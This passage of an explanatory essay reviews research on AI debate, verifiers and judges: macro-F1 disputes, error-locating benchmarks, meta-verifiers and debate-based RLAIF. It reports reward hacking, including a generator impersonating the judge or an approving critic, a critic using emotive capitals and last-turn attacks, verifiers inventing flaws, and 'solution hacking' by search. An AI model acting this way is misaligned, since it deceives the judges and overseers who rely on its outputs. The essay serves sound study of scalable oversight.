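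In the comments on *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal), a researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that its measure, macro-F1, could make debate look better than it is. Macro-F1 gives higher scores to judges that accept and reject answers equally often, even if they are guessing. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, a judge that guesses at random scores 0.50 if it accepts half of all answers but about 0.40 if it accepts nine out of ten. Since judges accept more answers in consultancy, debate could score higher without helping judges tell right answers from wrong ones.

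Elasky and colleagues replied with several checks. They calculated that a random judge that accepted solutions as often as the Qwen judge did would score 0.498 for debate and 0.487 for consultancy, a difference of about 0.01. The Qwen judge's actual scores differed by 0.14. They also used Youden's J, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, on which a guesser scores zero however often it rejects. J improved significantly in all five pairings that debate helped, including two in a later set of mathematics experiments. Ordinary accuracy also rose, by 7.6 to 10.9 points in the three original pairings.

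One example in their reply is wrong, or at least doesn't match their data. They wrote that the Opus judge always agreed with the consultant, which would give a macro-F1 of 0.378. But its macro-F1 in their results is about 0.615, and their error counts imply that the judge, though too agreeable, rejected 30% of the wrong answers. The error counts and the other checks still answer the objection.

The same researcher also objected that letting the critic agree with the solver makes this an elaborate grading system rather than an adversarial debate. Elasky and colleagues accepted that their format isn't adversarial. Their results therefore show what a critic can do when it is trying to be accurate. We can learn little from them about a critic rewarded for making the judge doubt, which is a problem for training.

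### Judges who borrow the critic's doubt

A judge can reject more wrong answers either by checking the critic's objection or by simply believing it. In one programming problem, the solver had to build a tree whose subtree sizes added up to a given total. Without a critic, the judge traced the examples supplied with the problem, marked several features of the program as safe, and accepted it. The critic pointed out that a tree with n nodes has a total of at least 2n − 1, but the program ruled out only totals below n. The judge then worked through a new case with three nodes, found that the program got it wrong, and rejected the solution.

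The gpt-oss judge did much less of this. A reviewing model looked for signs that judges had done their own checking before reaching a correct verdict. It found them in 82% of the gpt-oss judge's consultancies but only 31% of its debates. In one debate, the critic correctly objected that a program failed when its input was zero. The objection was specific enough to meet a strict standard, but the judge wrongly replied that the program handled zero as a special case and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

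Judges also did worse when the critic was mistaken. In code debates, the judge in the larger Qwen pair had a recall, roughly the share of cases it classified correctly, of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. For gpt-oss, the figures were 0.903 and 0.564. Elasky and colleagues suspect that much of the judges' success came from simply agreeing with a better critic. But some of the drop must have another cause, since a problem the critic gets wrong is probably hard for the judge too.

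When the critics erred, they usually endorsed a wrong answer. On the logic puzzles, they objected to a right answer in fewer than 2% of all cases. On code, they did so in 3% to 11%, often by tracing the program incorrectly and reporting a failure that wouldn't have happened. A judge that can't run the program has trouble spotting a made-up trace.

### Confidence and votes

In experiments by Carro and colleagues, which collected 507 human judgments, people who changed their answers after reading a debate mostly switched to the right one. Of the 92 people who answered the same question before and after a debate, 21% switched from the wrong statement to the right one and 4% switched the other way. Consultancy led people to the wrong statement about as often as to the right one. Of its 80 participants, 20% switched to the right statement and 22.5% to the wrong one, so accuracy fell from 51.3%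 to 48.8%.

A single persuasive AI model raised their confidence from 57% to 73% without making them more accurate. Confidence rose less among people who read debates. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues report a similar result for claims about COVID-19. Among people who began with mainstream scientific views and were wrong both before and after the session, confidence rose by 20.0% in consultancy and 9.9% in debate.

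The comparison between debate and consultancy in Carro and colleagues' study is weaker than the two headline results suggest. The debate group's improvement from 41.3% to 57.6% was statistically significant, but that group started ten points below the consultancy group. Afterwards, 53 of 92 people in the debate group were right, compared with 39 of 80 in the consultancy group, and a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

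People who were more confident after a debate were more often right. Accuracy was 61.3% overall, 74.0% when they were at least 75% confident, and 75.0% when they were at least 85% confident. Only 27.6% of judgments reached that 85% threshold, and the rest were still right about 56% of the time. The relationship between confidence and accuracy was weaker than in Khan and colleagues' debates. In Michael and colleagues' study, judges who were at least 95% sure after a human debate were right only 88% of the time. A judge's stated confidence therefore needs checking against that judge's record before anyone relies on it.

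Carro and colleagues also tested whether groups of judges could do better. They sorted people who had separately read the same debate into 72 groups of three and used their answers to calculate how each group would have voted. Majority voting was right 62.5% of the time. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence raised this to 65.3%, the highest accuracy in the human experiments.

Voting weighted by confidence got 47 of 72 groups right, compared with 45 for unweighted voting. Weighted voting was also two groups ahead before anyone read a debate, so both methods got 14 more groups right after the debates. The result supports combining independent judgments, but it gives almost no evidence that weighting them by confidence helps.

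Discussion helped less than voting. When people talked in small groups after reading a debate, their accuracy hardly changed (63.0% before, 62.2% after), but their average confidence rose from 66% to 71%. Among AI judges, discussion often made the minority give in. In groups of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for those in the majority. When the group had to reach a consensus, the figures were 54% and 5%.

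In groups of seven copies of the same model, minority judges gave in more often when they were right than when they were wrong. Those instructed to hold the true general belief abandoned a right answer 16.5% of the time, while those instructed to hold the false belief abandoned a wrong answer 8.6% of the time. In groups of different models, the pattern reversed, with minority judges abandoning right answers 11.1% of the time and wrong answers 27.8%. If one judge's doubt leads to a second opinion, the second judge should therefore record a verdict before hearing the first, and should preferably be a different model.

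Debate had mixed effects on AI judges. Without an instructed belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop was not quite statistically significant. These models could already answer many of the questions correctly, so reading two equally confident arguments could make them less sure of those answers.

### The limits of these designs

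The experiments measure verdicts, so the hit rates and false-alarm rates above don't separate judges who could say what was wrong from judges who only had a doubt.

The human judges also chose between two answers. A judge could reject the consultant's answer because the other one seemed more likely, without noticing anything wrong with the consultant's argument. An overseer reading a research report usually has no second answer to compare. Judges in consultancies also faced a consultant who was wrong half the time, which is a good reason to be suspicious. If only one argument in 20 were flawed, judges with the same ability should need much stronger suspicion before rejecting one.

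The reading questions mainly test whether a dishonest consultant can win by leaving out a passage. This resembles an AI agent hiding unfavourable results, but it isn't much like a long proof with one false step. Elasky and colleagues' judges could see everything they needed, but they were AI models working on problems with checkable answers. None of these experiments deliberately used obfuscated arguments, so their results may overstate how often an opponent could turn suspicion into a specific objection on harder work.

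### An experiment on the rule itself

None of these studies randomly assigned judges to different rules for rejecting an argument. Elasky and colleagues came closest, almost by accident. Their instructions for judging code told judges to call a program wrong only if they had a concrete input on which it failed, and to lean towards "correct" when in doubt. Under these rules an unexplained suspicion carried no weight, but a judge could still object to the program as a whole by giving a failing input, without locating the error.

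The rule sometimes led the judge to invent objections. In one case, the solver and critic both correctly said that a program worked. The judge claimed that it would overwrite the last item in a list, although the line just above prevented this, and supported the claim with two traces of the program that contradicted each other. Elasky and colleagues suspected that telling the judge to construct its own counterexample had encouraged it to make one up.

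They then removed the rule and ran the judges again. The Qwen 35B judge's macro-F1 rose from 0.692 to 0.774 in consultancy and barely changed in debate. The gpt-oss judge's fell from 0.777 to 0.753 in consultancy and from 0.787 to 0.732 in debate, partly because more of its verdicts came in a form the software couldn't read. But the researchers had removed four instructions together. Two limited when the judge could reject, and the other two told it to check the program itself and distrust the solver's defence. They also reported only macro-F1 for this comparison, so it isn't possible to tell whether judges without the rule rejected more wrong answers, fewer right ones, or both.

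A direct test would give the same arguments to three groups of judges, assigned at random:

- **Free rejection.** The judge may reject an argument for any reason, including a feeling that it is wrong.
- **Checkable objection.** The judge may reject an argument by naming a faulty step or by giving a global objection.
- **Named step.** The judge may reject an argument only by naming the step that is wrong.

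Each judge would read the argument and rate how likely it was to be flawed, before learning which rule applied. The judge would then have a fixed time to look for the error and give a verdict. Researchers would need to know which arguments were flawed and where, and should include some in which every stated step is true but the evidence is selective. They should also use real mistakes made by AI models as well as planted ones.

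The first ratings would show how well judges can sense a flaw before they find it. The verdicts would show how many correct suspicions judges discard under each rule and how many false alarms each rule prevents. Checking the named steps would show how often judges who rejected a flawed argument blamed the wrong part of it, and how often judges invented a fault in a sound argument because they had to name a step.

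The study would not need to be large to detect the main effect. The judge from the earlier examples has a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 20% when any suspicion counts. These rates fall to 45% and 5% when only named steps count. To have an 80% chance of detecting each difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 60 independent judgments of flawed arguments and 75 of sound ones under each rule.

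Finding out whether a rule makes judges more discerning, and not just stricter, would be much harder. In this example, d′ is about 1.4 under free rejection and 1.5 when the judge has to name a step. Detecting a difference this small would take roughly 3,300 judgments of each kind under each rule. AI judges could supply that many cheaply. With human judges, it would be more practical to first test whether the rule changes the two error rates by as much as the example assumes.

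## AI verifiers: noticing an error and locating it

Researchers have already collected some of the data such an experiment would need, but from AI judges. They give a model a written solution, with no debaters to help, and ask whether the solution contains an error and, in some tests, where. This model is called a verifier.

### Scoring a solution and naming the wrong step

Some verifiers score a solution as a whole, for example by giving a proof 0, 0.5 or 1, or by marking an answer right or wrong. Their scores can therefore reflect a suspicion that they can't tie to any step. Some tests instead require the verifier to name the first wrong step or declare that every step is correct.

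*ProcessBench* (2024) is a widely used test of the second kind, with 3,400 cases. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) explains how it scores verifiers. If E is the share of flawed solutions in which the verifier names exactly the right step, and S is the share of sound solutions that it passes, the score is:

F1 = 2 × E × S / (E + S)

A verifier that accepts every solution scores zero, because E is zero. A verifier that rejects a flawed solution but identifies the wrong step as the error gets no more credit than one that accepts it. The score therefore can't show how many errors a verifier noticed without locating them.

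Checking only the final answer would miss many of these errors. Among the solutions in *ProcessBench* that reached the correct answer, 3.5% contained a wrong step on grade-school problems and 51.8% did on a set of olympiad-level problems.

### Early results

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) introduced BIG-Bench Mistake, a test built from 2,186 chains of reasoning by Google's PaLM 2 model. The tasks were simple, such as sorting words alphabetically, and a typical mistake was leaving a word out of the sorted list. Annotators with no special expertise agreed almost perfectly about where the mistakes were. GPT-4, the best of five models, gave the right location, or correctly reported no mistake, only 53% of the time.

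Tyen and colleagues also checked whether the models could tell which final answers were wrong. They treated any reported mistake, wherever it was, as a verdict that the answer was wrong. When GPT-4 judged each step in turn, its average F1 score for these verdicts was between 76 and 86 on the five tasks. About 85% of the answers were wrong, so a verifier that rejected everything would have scored 78. GPT-4's scores are therefore weak evidence that it could detect errors it couldn't locate, even though they are much higher than 53%.

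Checking more thoroughly also produced more false alarms. When GPT-4 gave a single verdict on each word-sorting chain, it reported a mistake in 4 of the 34 chains that had none. When it wrote out its reasoning about every step, it reported a mistake in 14 of them, while the share of real mistakes it located rose only from 28% to 31%. Tyen and colleagues suggest that each check gives the model another chance to find fault, much as each extra round of questions does in the review that Zhang and colleagues study.

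Knowing where an error is helps in repairing a solution as well as in rejecting it. On a task about tracking swapped objects, PaLM 2 corrected 44% of its wrong answers when Tyen and colleagues told it which step to redo, compared with 20% when they picked a step at random. On most tasks, the repairs did more good than harm once about 60% to 70% of the locations were right.

*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) repeated the test with newer reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and found that they had begun to identify their own errors.

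### Right to reject, wrong about the step

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest comparison between noticing an error and locating it. Its dataset contains 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems, with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 as the solvers. Mathematicians marked every step, spending an average of 90 minutes on each solution, and found errors in 158 solutions and none in the other 42.

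The verifiers also marked every step. We can therefore use the same answers to see whether a verifier rejected a solution and whether the first step it marked wrong was the right one. The third column below is calculated from the published scores:

| Verifier | Flawed solutions rejected | First wrong step correctly named | Sound solutions rejected | d′ for rejection |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 68% | 14% | 2.6 |
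| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 51% | 19% | 2.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 80% | 51% | 12% | 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59% | 24% | 2% | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16% | 4% | 2% | 1.0 |

GPT-5 rejected 148 of the 158 flawed solutions but located the error in only 107 of those 148. Howe and Webb's correction for lucky guesses attributes only about two of the 148 rejections to luck, so nearly all of the other 41 were apparently based on real evidence. Counting only rejections that correctly located the error would have excluded more than a quarter of GPT-5's correct rejections and 62 of Gemini's 143.

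The verifiers gave reasons and marked a step, so these were not pure hunches. Some of the steps they marked may also have been wrong. Pandit and colleagues counted every step that relied on an earlier error as incorrect, so a verifier could miss the original error and correctly object to a later step that relied on it. In other cases, the verifier may have objected to a sound step, which the arguer could defend.

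The annotators' instructions said there was "no concrete step to mark" when a proof missed a possible case, and told them to mark the last step instead. A verifier could therefore notice the missing case, mark the step where it should have appeared, and still get the location wrong.

Gemini and Claude were about equally good at telling flawed solutions from sound ones, but Claude rejected far fewer. It rejected only one of the 42 sound solutions, compared with Gemini's eight, but it accepted 65 flawed ones, compared with Gemini's 15. A rejection from Claude was therefore stronger evidence of a flaw, though how much stronger is uncertain because the estimate depends on a single false alarm. Llama's low rejection rate instead reflects a poor ability to tell flawed solutions from sound ones, as measured by its low d′. Many weaker verifiers similarly marked almost every step as correct.

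These models are more than a year old, and today's best would probably score higher. But good results on easier problems may not hold on harder ones. A 72-billion-parameter model trained specifically to score mathematical steps had an F1 of 78.3 on ProcessBench and 37.3 on Hard2Verify.

Giving a verifier more time to reason helped. gpt-oss-120B's score for judging individual steps rose from 61 to 75 between the lowest and highest reasoning settings. A majority vote over as many as 16 quick attempts by the smaller gpt-oss-20B made almost no difference. Averaging the impressions of 39 radiologists worked much better, perhaps because copies of one model tend to miss the same errors.

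Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJury*, seem to have found the opposite about reasoning. On mathematics, 8 of 13 small models judged more accurately when they gave a verdict in at most ten tokens (a token is a word or part of one) than when they reasoned first. On general questions, 8 of the 13 did better with reasoning. But the judges were given the correct answer and, for quick verdicts, were told to look only at the final answer. On mathematics, the quick judges were therefore mostly comparing two results, which is a poor test of whether a model can notice an error.

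### Verifiers that invent flaws

Asking for a location can lead a verifier to find faults that aren't there. The table above uses answers in which the verifiers marked every step. Pandit and colleagues also asked them directly for the first wrong step, while allowing them to answer that there was none:

| Verifier | Sound solutions rejected: marking every step | Asked for the first wrong step | Wrong step located: marking every step | Asked for the first wrong step |
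|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 14% | 21% | 68% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19% | 48% | 51% | 53% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 10% | 48% | 42% | 40% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 19% | 14% | 52% | 46% |

The direct question made Gemini and gpt-oss-20B reject nearly half of the sound solutions, but they located about as many real errors as before. GPT-5 Mini rejected slightly fewer sound solutions than before, so the effect depends on the model. Developers who want a verifier to locate errors should test more than one way of asking.

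OpenAI had earlier found that models invented flaws when it trained them to criticise computer code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, and a critic model attached comments to the lines it flagged as wrong. Every comment therefore had a location, but some described bugs that didn't exist. Longer critiques were more likely to contain invented bugs and trivial complaints. One critique could identify a serious bug and also make a false claim, so a person had to check each comment separately.

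A verifier can also learn to invent flaws because its training doesn't penalise them. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe how this could have happened at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. They wanted a verifier that would read a proof, list its problems and give it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs, and the verifier earned:

reward = 1 − |verifier's score − mathematicians' score|

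Apart from a format check, the reward depended only on the verifier's agreement with the mathematicians' score. If the mathematicians gave a flawed proof 0, a verifier that also gave it 0 earned the full reward of 1, even if the error it described did not exist. A verifier with a correct but vague suspicion could therefore do as well by making up a reason as by finding the real one. People also make up reasons when they have to explain a judgment, but training could reinforce the habit in a verifier.

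Shao and colleagues added a second model, a meta-verifier, to check the verifier's objections. They trained the two models in stages:

1. They trained a first verifier with the reward above.
2. Mathematicians read its analyses and gave each one 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on whether the problems it described were real and justified its score.
3. They trained the meta-verifier to predict these grades.
4. They continued training the verifier, but multiplied its reward by the meta-verifier's grade.

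A correct score supported by an invented error now earns 1 × 0 = 0, while a correct score whose analysis deserves half marks earns 1 × 0.5 = 0.5.

The average grade for the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The meta-verifier gave these grades, and the verifier had been trained to earn high ones, so independent readers might have seen a smaller improvement. The verifier's scores for the proofs were as accurate as before, so training it to give better reasons apparently made its objections more useful without changing how well it recognised bad proofs.

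Shao and colleagues then used the verifier to help train a model that writes proofs. When they asked this model to write a proof and assess it together, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. They therefore based 76% of the reward on the proof's score and 24% on the accuracy and quality of the model's own assessment. A model that writes a worthless proof receives 0.24 if it accurately explains what is wrong with the proof, and nothing if it claims that the proof is perfect.

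As the proofs improved, their errors became harder for people to find, so Shao and colleagues automated the labelling too. The verifier analyses each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports a problem several times. An analysis is confirmed if most of these checks support it. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score are confirmed, the proof gets that score. If no reported problem is confirmed, the proof gets full marks. Otherwise, the proof is discarded or sent to a mathematician. This process replaced human labels entirely in the last two rounds of training, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

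This procedure gives no weight to an unconfirmed doubt, but it checks thoroughly before dismissing one. In a separate search for solutions to the hardest problems, a proof had to pass 64 analyses. If each had an independent 10% chance of finding a given error, all 64 would miss it about 0.1% of the time. But if the model can't recognise that kind of error, all 64 will miss it.

The meta-verifier can only check stated objections. Shao and colleagues found that checking a stated problem is easier than finding one from scratch, which is a strong practical reason to ask for specific objections. But this doesn't justify ignoring a verifier's low score when its explanation turns out to be wrong, because the scores were just as accurate before the meta-verifier was added, when more of the explanations were poor.

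### When an explanation removes a judge's doubt

The arguer's explanation can also persuade a judge to drop a correct suspicion. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested 14 AI models that can read text and images as judges. Each judge saw an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, then chose one of four verdicts, from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct", without giving a reason. The main test had 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones.

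Cai and colleagues kept the answers the same and changed only the text that came with them. These are the average rejection rates, with likelihood ratios calculated from them:

| Text accompanying the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Likelihood ratio of a rejection |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% | 1.8 |
| Plain explanation | 29.7% | 12.6% | 2.4 |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% | 2.4 |
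| General remarks that would fit any answer | 45.5% | 25.1% | 1.8 |
| Explanation written for another question | 74.5% | 54.0% | 1.4 |

After reading a plain explanation, the judges rejected fewer correct answers and fewer wrong ones, and each rejection became somewhat stronger evidence that the answer was wrong. If half the answers were wrong, the chance that a rejected answer was wrong would rise from about 65% to 70%. But the judges also accepted 70% of the wrong answers, up from 58%.

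The explanations mainly changed the judges' criterion, so they accepted more answers, both right and wrong. Their d′ did not clearly change, rising by an average of 0.04 (95% confidence interval −0.16 to 0.26). Average accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, because the extra right answers nearly made up for the extra wrong ones.

Even after calling a wrong answer "definitely incorrect", a judge accepted it 36% to 39% of the time when it then read a plausible explanation. Some of these reversals may have had little to do with the explanation, since judges also accepted such answers 10% of the time after reading general remarks with no relevant content.

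An ordinary explanation that supported the answer was enough to persuade judges, and persuasive techniques such as flattery and threats added nothing on average. But when the explanation belonged to another question, judges became much more likely to reject the answer, even if it was right. They evidently responded to whether the explanation matched the answer, which is a poor guide to whether the answer is correct for the image.

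Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, were exceptions and rejected more wrong answers when they had an explanation. The other results may overstate the problem for careful judging, because Cai and colleagues used the lowest reasoning setting available for each commercial model. The questions were also hard, and the judges could answer only 52% of them on their own. Being able to work out the answer protected the judges only partly. On an easier set, where they could answer 93%, persuasive arguments still reduced the rejection of wrong answers from 84% to 77%.

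Cai and colleagues tried five warnings. The two that worked best were telling the judge to be conservative about accepting answers and telling it to find its own answer first. The results varied widely. The conservative instruction raised one judge's rejection rate for wrong answers by 22.7 points and lowered another's by one point.

Elasky and colleagues' judges also dropped many correct doubts after reading a solver's explanation. A simple precaution is to record the judge's verdict on the answer before showing it the explanation. This works for a question about an image, which the judge can examine directly, but is less useful for a long proof, where the explanation may be the judge's only evidence.

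### Correct answers with no wrong step

A solution can also be unsatisfactory when its answer and all its steps are correct. For example, in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) use the term "solution hacking" for cases where a model finds the right answer by guessing, searching or checking candidates and skips the reasoning that the problem was meant to test.

One example problem asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model takes the sixth root, about 200,162, tests nearby odd numbers and multiplies groups of primes until one gives the right product. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because the model has replaced number theory with a search.

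Whether that is a fault depends on what the judge wants to know. Every whole number has only one prime factorisation, so six consecutive primes with the right product must be the correct answer. Someone who needs the primes should accept them, even though they show very little about whether the model can do number theory.

Other hacks leave the answer itself in doubt. A model may find a pattern in a few cases and treat it as general, or recall a likely chemical compound and check only that it fits the data. Each statement about the pattern or the compound may be true, but as with the subgroup paper, the solution depends on an unstated assumption, here that nothing else fits, which the model hasn't checked.

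Ren and colleagues argue that these solutions may get past verifiers that look for errors one step at a time, but that depends on the verifier's instructions. A verifier told to check only whether each statement is true will find nothing wrong, while one that must also check whether the conclusion follows, as Hard2Verify's annotators had to, can flag the last step. For the six primes, even the second verifier should find no error.

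To measure how common hacks are, Ren and colleagues had three AI models vote on whether each solution was one. The models flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, 28.3% of those to competition problems and 37.4% of those to Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions. Between 8.2% and 44.1% of the correct answers to the harder problems were hacks, depending on which model wrote the solutions.

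Measured against human experts' labels, the vote caught 61% of hacks and wrongly flagged 17% of legitimate solutions, for a likelihood ratio of 3.6. Only one expert labelled each solution, so the expert may be wrong in some of the disagreements. Ren and colleagues call their hack rates lower bounds because the vote missed more hacks than it wrongly flagged legitimate solutions. With these error rates, the vote would undercount hacks only if they made up more than about 30% of solutions. The rate for the hardest questions is therefore probably too low, but the rate for competition problems may be about right.

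Ren and colleagues also tried instructions that discouraged shortcuts and let a model say that it could not solve a problem rigorously. With the strictest version, three leading models declined to answer 22.5% of the hard problems. Their accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, but the share of answers that were both correct and properly derived fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. More than half of the lost correct answers were therefore ones the vote would have flagged. The models also gave up on some problems they could have solved properly.

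## What happens when vague doubt can win

When a judge can reject an argument because of a vague doubt, a critic that gains from rejections has an incentive to make the judge uneasy. In August 2026, Google DeepMind reported training a critic with this incentive.

### A critic rewarded for the judge's doubt

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* studies reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which trains one model on another model's verdicts. Alice, the generator, writes a solution to a competition mathematics problem, and Bob, the critic, reads it and responds. A single Gemini 2.5 Flash model plays both roles and can reason privately before writing in each. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judges whether Alice's final answer is right. The judge can solve about two thirds of the problems itself and stays the same throughout training.

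The judge votes eight times on each solution. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is the remaining share. If six votes go to Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. The team used the known correct answers only to measure the results of this training. For comparison, it also trained Alice without a critic and trained another model directly on the correct answers.

Without a critic, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. Although the judge could reject a solution for any reason, Alice learned to keep it from doubting her by adding comments that imitated the judge or an approving Bob. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained these impersonations. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

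With a critic, the judge's verdicts tracked the truth for much longer, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%. The peak was 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for the model trained on correct answers, so debate recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 points between them, or about 45%. The team thinks the lasting accuracy matters more than the higher peak, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training. Some of that lasting accuracy may reflect slower training, since the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate.

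### Why Bob needed a word limit

In these debates, Bob had a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words and lost some of his reward if he exceeded it. In earlier runs without a limit, his critiques grew much longer, he won on almost every problem, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. The judge treated length as a sign of a good objection. If a judge rejects everything, its hit rate and false-alarm rate are both 100%, so a rejection has a likelihood ratio of 1. Alice then earns nothing whether she is right or wrong, and training can't teach her to prefer right answers.

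The word limit took away Bob's advantage from length and probably pushed him towards a single objection that the judge could check. In one debate with a 100-word limit, Alice had to find the smallest possible value of an expression involving three positive numbers. She calculated that a certain sum was at least about 3.62 and assumed it could equal that value. Bob answered that it couldn't, because an equation that needed three positive solutions would then have only one real solution. The judge tried at length to solve the problem and never found the right answer, but it confirmed Bob's point and rejected Alice's solution.

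The 150-word limit may not give a critic enough room to explain a subtle error. The team acknowledges that it may suppress good critiques and let some flawed solutions through.

The team's post about *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes how, even with the limit, Bob wrote in bold and capitals and told the judge that Alice's solution contained a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". He pointed out real gaps, but he also complained about trivial ambiguities, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. Early in training he often conceded that a solution was right, but later he rarely did. One version of his instructions was to be an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions, and another was to give the strongest evidence against Alice. He ended up behaving the same way under both because the reward was the same.

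The second set of instructions explicitly allowed a vague doubt. If Bob couldn't find a mistake, he was supposed to tell the judge which part needed the most attention, without suggesting that the solution was correct, since he might have missed something. In one debate he asked the judge to look carefully at Alice's derivative of (ln t)/t, without saying that anything was wrong with it. The derivative was correct, and Alice could only reply that it was. Bob could have written a similar remark about any solution, so it is no evidence of an error, though it may still be useful as a suggestion about where to look.

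The team has a reasonable defence of Bob's behaviour. After training, it keeps only Alice's first response and discards Bob. It compares him to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty, and accepts that Bob may lie if this makes Alice's solutions better. Such lying is easier to accept in training than when people are deciding whether to use Alice's answer.

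These results are mainly evidence against trusting doubts that a critic has produced. If the judge records a suspicion before reading Bob's critique, Bob can't influence it, but the runs without a critic show that Alice still can.

### Why another team's critics did more damage

Another team published an update on similar experiments in July 2026. The critic in those experiments learned to condemn both right and wrong solutions in harsh, emotive language, and the judge increasingly rejected right ones. In debates where the critic spoke twice, it sometimes agreed with the solution at first and then attacked it in the final turn, when the other side could no longer answer. The accuracy of the solutions rose anyway. Perhaps the judge still rejected wrong solutions somewhat more often than right ones, which would have left a small reward for being right.

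*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* attributes the difference partly to the other team's use of easier problems. That team's model could already solve and judge them well, so the team restricted the model's reasoning to make the task harder. When a critic sees few real errors, it has more incentive to learn to persuade instead of learning to find errors. The other team's critics could also write much longer critiques. DeepMind's own critic came to dominate when it had no word limit, so the limit may explain much of the difference. Neither team tested these features separately, so the cause is uncertain.

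A protocol that works with one judge may fail with another of similar size. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on grade-school mathematics against several fixed judges, with no critic. Late in training, the strongest judge accepted about half of the wrong answers, while the others accepted between 76% and 99%.

Developers may not need to reward a critic for creating doubt. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, sampled 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then simulated each side choosing whatever worked best on the judge. On programming problems, choosing the solutions that the judge rated highest reduced accuracy. Adding an ordinary critique prevented this, and choosing the critiques that made the judge most doubtful added almost nothing. But the main experiments covered only 28 questions and couldn't detect small effects.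 DeepMind's preliminary runs also suggest the opposite, since critics that didn't train alongside Alice gave no improvement over having no critic.

In the Arcadia experiments, false objections also made the judge less likely to believe real ones. The critics could not reason privately, so they often listed several supposed flaws and withdrew them before finding a real one. By then, the judge had become suspicious of the critic.

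### Human judges and persuasive style

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether style also sways people. Each of 369 participants read one AI-written debate about a detective story and decided which of two suspects was guilty. In most debates, one side used a style designed to exploit a known bias. That side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect, so the researchers could separate the effect of style from the effect of being right. They preregistered their hypotheses.

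| What the manipulated side did | Shift towards that side | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Anchored the judge on early information | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Used logical fallacies | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Used technical-sounding jargon | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Argued at greater length | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| All four combined | 8.6 points | 2.9 to 14.2 |

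Only the combined effect was statistically significant. The longer arguments also included an extra supporting reason, so some of their apparent effect may have been a sensible response to more evidence. The researchers kept only manipulations that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, which probably made the average effect larger. But they didn't train a model to exploit people's biases, and a trained model might find more effective methods.

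Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. This suggests a large advantage for the first speaker, though the stories themselves could explain some of it, because there were only four and the speaking order never changed within a story.

Only 88 participants correctly identified which side had used a manipulative style. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Noticing the manipulation may have protected them, or they may already have been more careful readers. Most people didn't identify it, even when asked about it in a questionnaire afterwards.

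### Auditing a verdict that has no reasons

If a judge rejects an argument and says only that it seemed wrong, nobody can tell from that verdict whether jargon or length influenced the judge. An auditor has to look for a pattern across many verdicts. If a judge chooses the manipulated side 58.6% of the time when the two sides are otherwise equally convincing, a bias about the size Liu and colleagues found, the auditor would need about 130 debates with the manipulation on one side and another 130 with it on the other. That would give an 80% chance of detecting the bias at the 5% significance level.

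A stated reason is much easier to check than a vague doubt. If the judge says that a suspect's alibi contradicts a witness, the auditor can check the story to see whether it does.

The reasons judges give can also show which kinds of evidence lead them to the truth. In the detective study, 242 participants explained their decisions. Those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Liu and colleagues suggest that directing judges towards such evidence might help, but the difference is only a correlation, and some stories may have had clearer physical evidence than others.

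However, like the shoppers choosing stockings, a participant swayed by jargon could sincerely give another reason, such as a footprint. A stated reason gives others a claim about the argument to check, but it doesn't prove that the judge was unbiased. Someone still has to compare verdicts across many cases to detect bias.

A judge's past record of hits and false alarms can't replace reasons, since it doesn't show whether the judge treated this argument fairly.

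### What a model can learn from a rejection

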